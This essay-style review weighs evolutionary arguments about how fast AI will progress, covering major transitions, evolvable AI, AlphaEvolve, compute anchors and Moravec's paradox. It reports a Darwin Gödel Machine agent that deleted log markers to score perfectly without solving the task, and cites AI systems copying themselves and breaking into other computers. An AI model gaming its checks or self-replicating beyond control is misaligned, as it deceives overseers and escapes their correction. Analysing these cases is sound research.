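A second test, balancing a pole, produced weaker results. The evolved networks balanced it no better than untrained ones. Their responses to situations were consistent, however, and partly matched those of the successful networks. Midler and Pan Vazquez interpret this as hidden learning, but they reported no faster training on this task.

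If the main result holds up, it is a striking gain in the rate of learning, but it took an enormous amount of computation. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes through the data for each, 4,000 generations add up to 40 million passes. The result saves about 1,450 passes each time a network is trained afterwards, so it would have to be used about 28,000 times to make up for the search. Evolution can make up for such a long search because billions of animals use the result. AI developers can get a similar benefit more efficiently by training one large model by gradient descent, keeping everything it has learned and using its weights as the starting point for each new task.

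## AI systems that evolve, and the claim of a new major transition

Engineers can replace the random mutations of laboratory evolution with suggestions from a language model. The model reads a program and its score, then proposes a change that might improve it. Such searches have already produced new mathematics. Some biologists think that AI systems may soon evolve in a fuller sense, and that this would begin a stage in the history of life comparable to the origin of complex cells. Even if they are right, the theory they rely on may not support the conclusion that AI capabilities would then grow much faster.

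### What counts as a major transition

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the theory of major transitions in 1995 to explain how some lineages became so complex. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their list of eight:

1. Replicating molecules came together in compartments.
2. Independent replicators joined up into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over most of the work of RNA.
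4. Simple cells gave rise to eukaryotes.
5. Asexual organisms gave rise to sexual populations.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to multicellular ones.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies, as ants did.
8. Primate societies became human societies, with language.

Their definition covered both new ways of storing information and the merging of independent units. Language is clearly a new way of storing information, but people who speak still reproduce as individuals. Critics therefore complained that their list of transitions mixed different kinds of event.

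Szathmáry kept language as a major transition when he revised the theory in 2015. His new list has seven transitions, from the first protocells to human societies with language, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Others, including the biologist Matthew Herron, prefer a stricter test that counts only the formation of a new kind of individual, which excludes language. The standard examples that pass this test are the eukaryotic cell, multicellular life and insect colonies, as *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains. The units that combine can be related, like the cells of an animal, or unrelated, like the two microbes that merged into the first eukaryote.

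Chromosomes illustrate how a change in inheritance can help later evolution. Imagine a primitive cell that needs ten genes, each a separate molecule. The cell copies every gene once before it divides, and each of the resulting molecules drifts into one of the two daughter cells at random. A daughter receives at least one copy of a given gene with probability 3/4, so it receives all ten with probability

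(3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

If the ten genes are joined together, they are inherited together and the probability is 3/4. Linked genes also replicate at the same time, so none can gain by replicating faster than the others. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* suggests that ordinary advantages like these may have been enough for chromosomes to spread. Organisms with chromosomes could then evolve networks of cooperating genes, which unlinked replicators could not have done. The boost to later evolution was a by-product, and this account does not determine its size or timing.

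### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry applied the theory to machines in *Evolvable AI*. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. That requires copies that inherit differences that selection can act on.

They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people choose what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, much as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry describes one of their examples of the ecosystem scenario, software called Tierra in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

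Breeders can select AI systems for ability directly, but an open ecosystem favours systems that copy themselves successfully, and a system may do that by becoming simpler. Tierra's parasites dropped the code for reproduction and used their neighbours' code instead, much as Lenski's bacteria became fitter by losing the genes for digesting ribose. AI systems that escaped human control and evolved might therefore be dangerous without becoming any better at mathematics or engineering.

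Müller and colleagues still expect evolution to be a powerful source of AI capability. They argue that AI becoming complex enough to evolve greater complexity may matter more than AI matching human intelligence. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons: AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned, and they can improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. AI systems can also borrow code from unrelated systems, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares to bacteria picking up each other's genes.

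In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) used a mathematical model to estimate how much difference this would make. In the model, the environment changes suddenly, so a population's usual behaviour is no longer the best and the population grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao counted the generations it takes to recover 99% of the lost growth.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
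|---|---|
| One in 10,000 already behaves in the best way, and its descendants take over | 145 |
| Individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap per generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement | 22 |
| They also try one variation per generation, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| The same with ten variations, keeping the best | 3.9 |

The second figure is easy to check. In this model the lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between actual and best behaviour, so recovering 99% of it means reducing the gap to a tenth, and 0.9²² is about 0.1. When individuals also try variations, each generation multiplies the gap by

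(1 − λ)(1 − ρU)

where λ is the share that learning closes, ρ is the largest share that any variation can close, and U is a random number between 0 and 1, the highest of several if there are several variations. More variations bring U closer to 1 but leave ρ unchanged, so the benefit soon runs out. Even 20 variations per generation only reduce the time to about 3.7 generations.

The model assumes that every variation is a step in the right direction. This is very generous for a hard problem, where finding the right direction is most of the difficulty. The figures fairly illustrate how much good suggestions would help, but whether an AI system can make them is a separate question that needs experiments.

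### Humans and AI as one individual

Paul Rainey's laboratory bred the bacteria that evolved to switch cellulose production on and off. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether a different transition is possible, in which people and AI become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. Their model is the eukaryotic cell. One of the microbes that formed it became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

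Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which this might begin:

- **AI that lasts but does not reproduce.** Large AI systems could change which people have the most children, simply by shaping how everyone communicates and makes decisions. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, because companies keep retraining and updating them.
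- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Independent lineages of AI could form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did.
- **AI that children inherit.** Each child could receive an AI system derived from those of its parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that this would take only a rule for copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

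The first route produces no new individual, because no combination of human and AI has offspring. The other two could in principle produce one, and Rainey warns that the humans in it might end up in the position of the mitochondria.

This process would be too slow to explain the pace of AI. If selection acts on families and their inherited AI systems, one round takes about 25 years, while developers release new models every few months. Selection would also favour the combinations of family and AI that left the most descendants, which need not be the most intelligent. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) makes the related point that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual without becoming a single mind.

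Evolution would be faster in Rainey's example of businesses. Firms compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy that system to start another firm, and the market would then select among lineages of firms. This seems the most plausible version of the idea, and it could reward ability directly. It is still speculation, and nobody has measured how closely the new firms would resemble the original.

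### Current AI against the criteria

| Criterion | Does current AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A new way to store or pass on information | Arguably. Developers can copy everything a network has learned, but much of that came from human writing |
| Formerly independent units reproduce only as parts of a larger one | No. People have children without AI |
| Systems leave more or fewer copies because of inherited differences | Yes, where developers build new versions from successful old ones |
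| Selection happens outside human control | There is no good evidence of it yet |
| Human–AI combinations have offspring that resemble them | No, though parents do pass on devices and accounts |

AI may count as a major transition under the broad definition, which also includes language, but it clearly fails the strict one. The dispute over human control is less settled. Boudry argues that even the most evolutionary AI systems are domesticated, because people choose the tests that decide which versions survive. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems broke into other computers to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve. Self-copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible, but that evolution would also require inherited differences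 and many generations of competition.

For now the best evidence about evolving AI comes from systems that people breed.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that improves computer programs as follows:

1. A person provides a starting program and a function that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of programs, along with other good programs for inspiration.
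3. A language model reads them and their scores, and proposes changes to the parent.
4. A computer runs the new program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found one that took fewer, worked for ordinary numbers and could be used repeatedly on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. This method uses complex numbers, but a later version in a catalogue from the Université de Lille doesn't need them.

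The researchers also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched answers are probably already the best possible. Some of the improvements were tiny. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős, for example, the best known bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. When gains level off like this, the problem may have little room left for improvement, in which case the leveling off isn't evidence of a limit on AI.

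AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of suggestions from its language model, compared with millions for its predecessor, FunSearch. The two systems differ in several ways, but AlphaEvolve gets better results with a better language model, while FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones. This supports Müller and colleagues' view that informed variation can be far more efficient than blind mutation. However, the language model acquired its information through gradient descent on human writing, so the speed of this kind of evolution depends on earlier learning by a different process.

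AlphaEvolve also depends on people. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used it spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Outside groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's own models.

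The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code that lets it read and edit files and run tests. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 31%.

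The agents made these large gains by changing their own code, which is why people cite the system as an early form of self-improvement. But the language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and instructions. Better tools can presumably improve a fixed model's results only so far, though 80 rounds are too few to show where the limit is. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 successor, AIDE², an AI research agent that also repeatedly rewrites its own code.

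In a more recent and much larger example, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on whatever looked promising. After about 88 hours they had a proposed solution, in which the equations break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They spent another 17 hours writing it out in Lean and verifying it. Lo and Zhao compare this to evolution. The comparison is reasonable, but the agents shared their findings deliberately, so the process is at least as much like culture.

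### When the gains level off

Headline results come from successful searches, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Each run consisted of 100 steps on one of six mathematics problems or ten programming-contest problems.

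Most runs had a few sudden improvements and were otherwise flat. The best program appeared about halfway through the typical contest run and about three-quarters of the way through the typical mathematics run. It was usually only four to six changes away from the starting program, so most of the suggestions did not contribute to it.

The systems also often restored code they had removed. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The most common change was to adjust numerical settings, although changes to a program's basic design were more likely to raise its score. The researchers tuned the settings of 15 unfinished mathematics programs with a standard method, using only 24 tests for each. In 13 cases this matched or beat the best score from the full evolutionary run. In the most extreme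 case, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

This is strong evidence that these searches were inefficient. It's weaker evidence of a ceiling, because tuning found better programs that the searches had missed. A run of 100 steps is also short, and the language models were older than today's best.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much the breakthroughs depended on luck, much as Blount tested the origin of citrate use in bacteria. For each of 36 breakthroughs, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but its new programs typically recovered about 76% of the score. A breakthrough was therefore partly repeatable once the search had reached the right point. The experiment doesn't show how much luck the search needed to reach that point, because the prompts already contained the earlier programs.

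### When selection rewards the wrong thing

A bad scoring function can be worse than a slow search. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their scoring code checked the agents' logs for certain markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, without solving the problem.

In Lo and Zhao's model, more search does not correct a wrong target. Agents given a wrong target approached it exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one, and their measured performance improved throughout. Trying more variations only made them reach the wrong target sooner.

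The contest problems provide a milder example. The systems could see their scores on public tests, but the organisers' private tests decided the result. Two of the four systems did worse on the private tests for at least 30% of the problems they attempted, even as their public scores rose. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

Across these successes and failures, selection works quickly when a language model knows enough to make sensible suggestions and a computer can score them reliably with little computation. Matrix multiplication is ideal because a program can check whether a method is correct and count its steps. Novikov and colleagues accept that their approach leaves out tasks that need manual experiments. In such fields the suggestions may be just as good, but each one could take weeks to test. If the test poorly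 measures what people want, faster selection will also produce unwanted results sooner.

### Does the label predict a rate?

Even if everyone agreed to call AI a major transition, it would be hard to say what should happen next, because the earlier transitions had such different consequences. Eukaryotic cells and language both made later evolution or progress possible, but the results took a long time to appear. More than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and large animals, and people had language for tens of thousands of years, perhaps much longer, before they began to farm.

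It is also unclear how anyone would know the transition had started. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, like the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but point out that it has no measurable thresholds. They want regulators to check whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary process. That would be a useful test of risk, but a system could contain such a process and still improve very slowly, as most of the runs Pelleriti and colleagues recorded did.

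The label is therefore a description, not a basis for forecasts. The useful part of Müller and colleagues' argument is that evolution can go much faster than it does in organisms if variation is informed and improvements are inherited. AlphaEvolve is good evidence for this. To predict how fast, one would need to know how many suggestions help, what resources each test takes and how often the score is misleading. Researchers can measure all of these in AI systems without deciding whether a transition is under way.

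## Forecasts drawn from evolution, compared with the record of AI

Several researchers have based forecasts about AI on evolutionary arguments, and by late 2026 there is enough of a record to check them. The most detailed is from Ajeya Cotra, who estimated in 2020, while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, how much computation it would take to build human-level AI. Moravec's much older forecast was about which skills would be hardest to automate.

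| Forecast | Source | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI needs about as much computation as evolution used | Cotra, 2020 | Almost certainly far too high for gradient descent |
| The abilities that evolution refined longest are the hardest to automate | Moravec, 1988 | Mathematics did fall before robotics, but mostly for another reason |
| AI gains capability in a sudden jump, as humans did | Yudkowsky, 2013; Soares, 2022 | No such jump so far, but nobody gave a date |
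| AI levels off near human ability | Usually an unstated assumption | False in mathematics, unsettled for much ordinary work |

### The computation that evolution used

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They assumed that each of the 10¹⁹ insects alive today has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. The result is 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because all the people alive at any time before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

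The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

- Models that treat groups of neurons as one unit need about 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron.
- Simple models of single neurons need about 1,000.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, needs 1.2 million.
- Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need up to about 10¹⁰.

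To fit a billion years into one, the replay has to run a billion times faster than life did. The range is therefore

Lowest: 10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS

Highest: 10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ FLOPS × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

The paper gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but its own inputs imply a low end a thousand times higher, at 10³⁴. Perhaps Shulman and Bostrom counted the saving from the least computationally demanding models twice. The error affects their claim that even a century of improving chips would not close the gap. The fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS. At their assumed rate of a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century multiplies that by about 10¹⁵, to roughly the 10³¹ they printed. Reaching the corrected figure would take another 20 years, so the correction strengthens their claim.

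A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole replay requires between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. This total is easier to compare with AI training than a speed is, because it doesn't depend on how long the replay takes.

Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the same kind. As the research institute Epoch AI defines it, the computation needed to train transformative AI equals the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation. Cotra assumed that the average animal in our history performed about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10,000 FLOPS, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so

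10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times Cotra's own figure.

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ is close to the bottom of the corrected range from 2012, partly because two differences happen to cancel. A typical nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have some 30 times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's animals, but each neuron takes about 30 times more computation than in their least demanding model. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses a thermodynamic method and suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰, though the number is too uncertain to justify three significant figures.

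Sempere objects that a replay would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their neurons, and nobody knows how detailed those surroundings need to be. This could raise the figure enormously. The video game Minecraft needs roughly 500 billion FLOPS. Running one Minecraft world for all 10¹⁶ seconds would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. If each worm needed its own world of that quality, however, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the neurons would account for a negligible share. Shulman and Bostrom were more hopeful, since a well-designed test might measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime.

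The other objection is the observation selection effect. The anchor counts the computation on one planet, and we could only have evolved on a planet where the process worked. If it works on a fraction f of such planets, someone who reran it should expect to need

10⁴¹ / f FLOP

If f is one in a thousand, the figure is 10⁴⁴. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence case it is 10¹⁰⁴¹, which makes the anchor useless. For a rerun of evolution, the evolution anchor is an upper bound on the compute needed to build AI only if our ancestors were not extraordinarily lucky, though people often treat it as an upper bound without that condition.

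### What training has taken so far

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That may be out of date, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is roughly fifty million times what GPT-1 took in 2018, but evolution's 10⁴¹ is 100 trillion times larger again. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and even at that pace they would need another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹.

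The evolution anchor has not been disproved, because no AI system yet matches people at everything. But models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP already prove new theorems and write most kinds of software, and the abilities they still lack are very unlikely to require 100 trillion times as much compute.

GPT-6 Astra learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. A training run starts with the results of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP and doesn't repeat that computation, so its smaller size doesn't show that evolution's computation was nearly all wasted. Nobody has tried to evolve intelligence on a computer starting from the first neurons, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms remains untested.

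Cotra also considered a much lower figure, the lifetime anchor, which counts only the computation one human brain does as it matures. Cotra estimates that a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years. Training Grok-3, which in February 2025 became the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, took a hundred times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, yet the model could not do most of what an adult can. Human-level AI by current methods therefore requires more compute than the lifetime anchor and, almost certainly, far less than the evolution anchor. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

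### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in a forecast that combined six anchors with trends in computing. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the forecast's median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and slightly less than an 80% chance this century. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

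The biology had little to do with the error. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so removing them barely changes the forecast. The main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result with less computation. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, because transformative AI is a harder target. The actual improvement was about threefold a year, perhaps because harder problems leave more room for better methods.

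Small differences in a yearly rate soon become large ones. Cotra's report and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson expected effective computation, meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to human-level AI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, and the time to cover that is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

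12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the date moves from 2042 to 2032. John Crox's fuller recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently, and thought that comparing their computation seemed reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. An earlier failed forecast supports him. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so by about 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

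Yudkowsky also argued that anyone could have predicted that an estimate based on evolution would be too high, because evolution requires no understanding of minds. People learn more about building AI over time and rarely forget it, so the most efficient known method needs less and less computation.

Yudkowsky was right about the evolution anchor. His objection to computation-based forecasts in general is less convincing. He expected new discoveries to make them obsolete, but Astral Codex Ten finds that none had done so by 2026, and most of the progress since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms. He did correctly expect AI to arrive sooner than Cotra's median forecast.

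Computation still seems to be a poor guide to capability in individual cases. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5's total, including experiments, was probably higher. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

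### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, while no machine could see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that perception and movement are the result of perhaps a billion years of selection, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We find mathematics hard because selection has had little time to improve our ability to do it, so a machine has less to match. In general, the older an ability is, the harder it should be to automate. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

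Mathematics and robotics in 2026 fit it well. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) gives the best score at the July 2025 launch as about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%.

Robots are a long way from that. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised systems can do better at a single job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts with 96% success, but a person who can do that job can also do others, such as clearing a table.

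The fit gets much worse when we add other abilities. The dates here are rough.

| Ability | Age in our lineage | When machines matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Under 2,000 years | 1997 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Over 500 million years, for sight | About 2015 |
| Transcribing speech | Perhaps a few hundred thousand years, for language | About 2017 |
| Solving research-level mathematics problems | A few thousand years | 2026 |
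| Handling everyday objects | Tens of millions of years, for primate hands | Not yet |

AI mastered mathematics about ten years after object recognition, whereas if evolutionary age determined difficulty, it would have mastered mathematics long before. Labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing, which could explain the mismatch, but Moravec's rule then needs a lot of adjustment to fit the record.

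The amount of available data explains the order better. Object recognition improved quickly once researchers had more than a million labelled photographs to train on. Language models had text from the internet, and in mathematics a computer can also check the answers. Robots have had far less data to learn from. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which is roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 84,000 years to finish. The robot model π0 learned in 2024 from about 10,000 hours of recorded robot movement, a little over one year.

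Robots also have hardware problems, such as clumsy hands and poor touch sensors, but these can't explain the 39 failures in the simulated test, which used no physical hardware.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Evolution left a great deal of knowledge about bodies and objects in our genes and reflexes, and nobody can download it the way they can download published mathematics. An ability's age may therefore roughly indicate how much unwritten knowledge it depends on, while the speed of automation depends on whether engineers can find a substitute for that knowledge. Companies are now collecting much more data from robots. If robots' hands remain clumsy even with as much data as language models had, Moravec's explanation will look considerably more plausible than it does today.

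### Sutton and Karpathy on animals as a model

If animals get much of their ability from evolution, they may be a poor model for machines that have to get it some other way. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagreed about this in autumn 2025.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September that large language models are a dead end because they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Squirrels don't go to school, and Sutton thought that anyone who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, since language is only a thin layer on top. His view is close to Moravec's, and it also implies that the old, unglamorous abilities are the hard part.

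Karpathy replied in the essay *Animals vs Ghosts* that animals are a bad example of systems that learn everything from experience. A zebra can run soon after birth, before it has had time to learn by trial and error, because most of that ability comes from evolution. AI developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy sees pre-training on human text as a crude substitute for it. He considers the resulting model less like an animal than a ghost, because it statistically imitates the people who wrote the text.

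Karpathy's example of a zebra that can run minutes after birth is a strong argument against learning from scratch. It is also a reason for caution about nearly every inference from animals to AI, since AI systems, which Karpathy calls "ghosts", need not have an animal's strengths or limits.

Later events have partly supported both of them. Models have made some of their largest recent gains through the kind of reinforcement learning Sutton helped to develop, practising on problems with checkable answers. But this practice followed pre-training on human text, a stage Sutton considered a distraction. Models also began doing research mathematics before anyone had built a robot as agile and adaptable as a squirrel, so understanding the squirrel was evidently not a prerequisite for that work.

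Sutton's answer to the mathematical results is that mathematics is a special case. In the interview, he said that one can calculate the consequences of an assumption in mathematics, while the physical world has to be learned. His forecast is about systems that keep learning from what happens to them in the world, and it remains untested because current models mostly stop learning when their training ends.

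### A sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI to gain capability abruptly, in Soares's case through a sharp left turn. If AI had already made such a jump, one place to look for it would be in the scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

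L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. The formula has no jumps at any scale, so progress looks gradual.

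People don't use models to get a lower loss, however, and small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which have to go right, and a model gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of finishing is p¹⁰⁰:

| Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Someone who tracked only finished tasks would see an ability appear almost suddenly, even though the error rate had been falling steadily.

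The evaluator METR uses a measure that falls between these two. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. If a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate of h per hour of work, its chance of completing a task of t hours is e^(−ht), and its time horizon is

ln(2) / h

Halving the error rate then doubles the horizon, so a steady percentage fall in errors produces exponential growth in horizons.

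METR has found roughly that pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that horizons on its tasks, which are largely software, double about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Before that, they doubled roughly every seven months. Astral Codex Ten places the change around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computation on each question, and regards it as a kink in the trend rather than a new paradigm.

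In another sign of acceleration, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. So far the record of AI progress fits Christiano's expectation of fast but fairly continuous progress better than it fits a sudden leap, like a species going from stone tools to rockets with nothing comparable in between.

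A steady trend can hide a sudden jump in a particular ability. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. About six months later, OpenAI reported 99% for GPT-6 Astra. The horizon curve did not indicate that this gain was coming.

Gingerich found that our ancestors' brains grew at an ordinary rate from one generation to the next. An observer who measured only skulls would have seen two unremarkable bursts of growth followed by little change, and would have missed farming, writing and the Moon landing. METR's time horizons measure ability better than skulls do, but they cover mostly software, and an AI system's effect on the world could change much faster than its score.

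The forecast of a jump also came with conditions that AI has not yet clearly met. Yudkowsky's argument applies once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and people still do a good part of that work. Soares gave no date or capability level by which the turn should have happened. The smooth record since 2020 is evidence against a jump at capability levels that AI has already passed, but much weaker evidence about higher levels.

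### A ceiling near human level

Almost nobody has stated the ceiling argument as a forecast or put a date on it. Miles's 2024 essay comes closest, but it exempts AI. Still, anyone who assumes that human minds are near the best attainable should expect AI to slow down as it approaches the best humans. In several fields, AI has instead passed them without slowing down. Chess programs did so in the 1990s and Go programs in 2016.

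Mathematics is a better test than games, which have fixed rules. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI posted manuscripts that month with solutions or progress on 372 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate leaves plenty of room for improvement, but no mathematician has produced so many results at once. On FrontierMath, scores rose from 5% to 98% without stalling near the level of a good human mathematician.

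A model that learns by imitating people might never do much better than they do. This is a better reason than evolution to expect a plateau at the human level. It seems to be a real weakness of imitation, but models can get past it by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Much ordinary work has no such check, and models do worse at it. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

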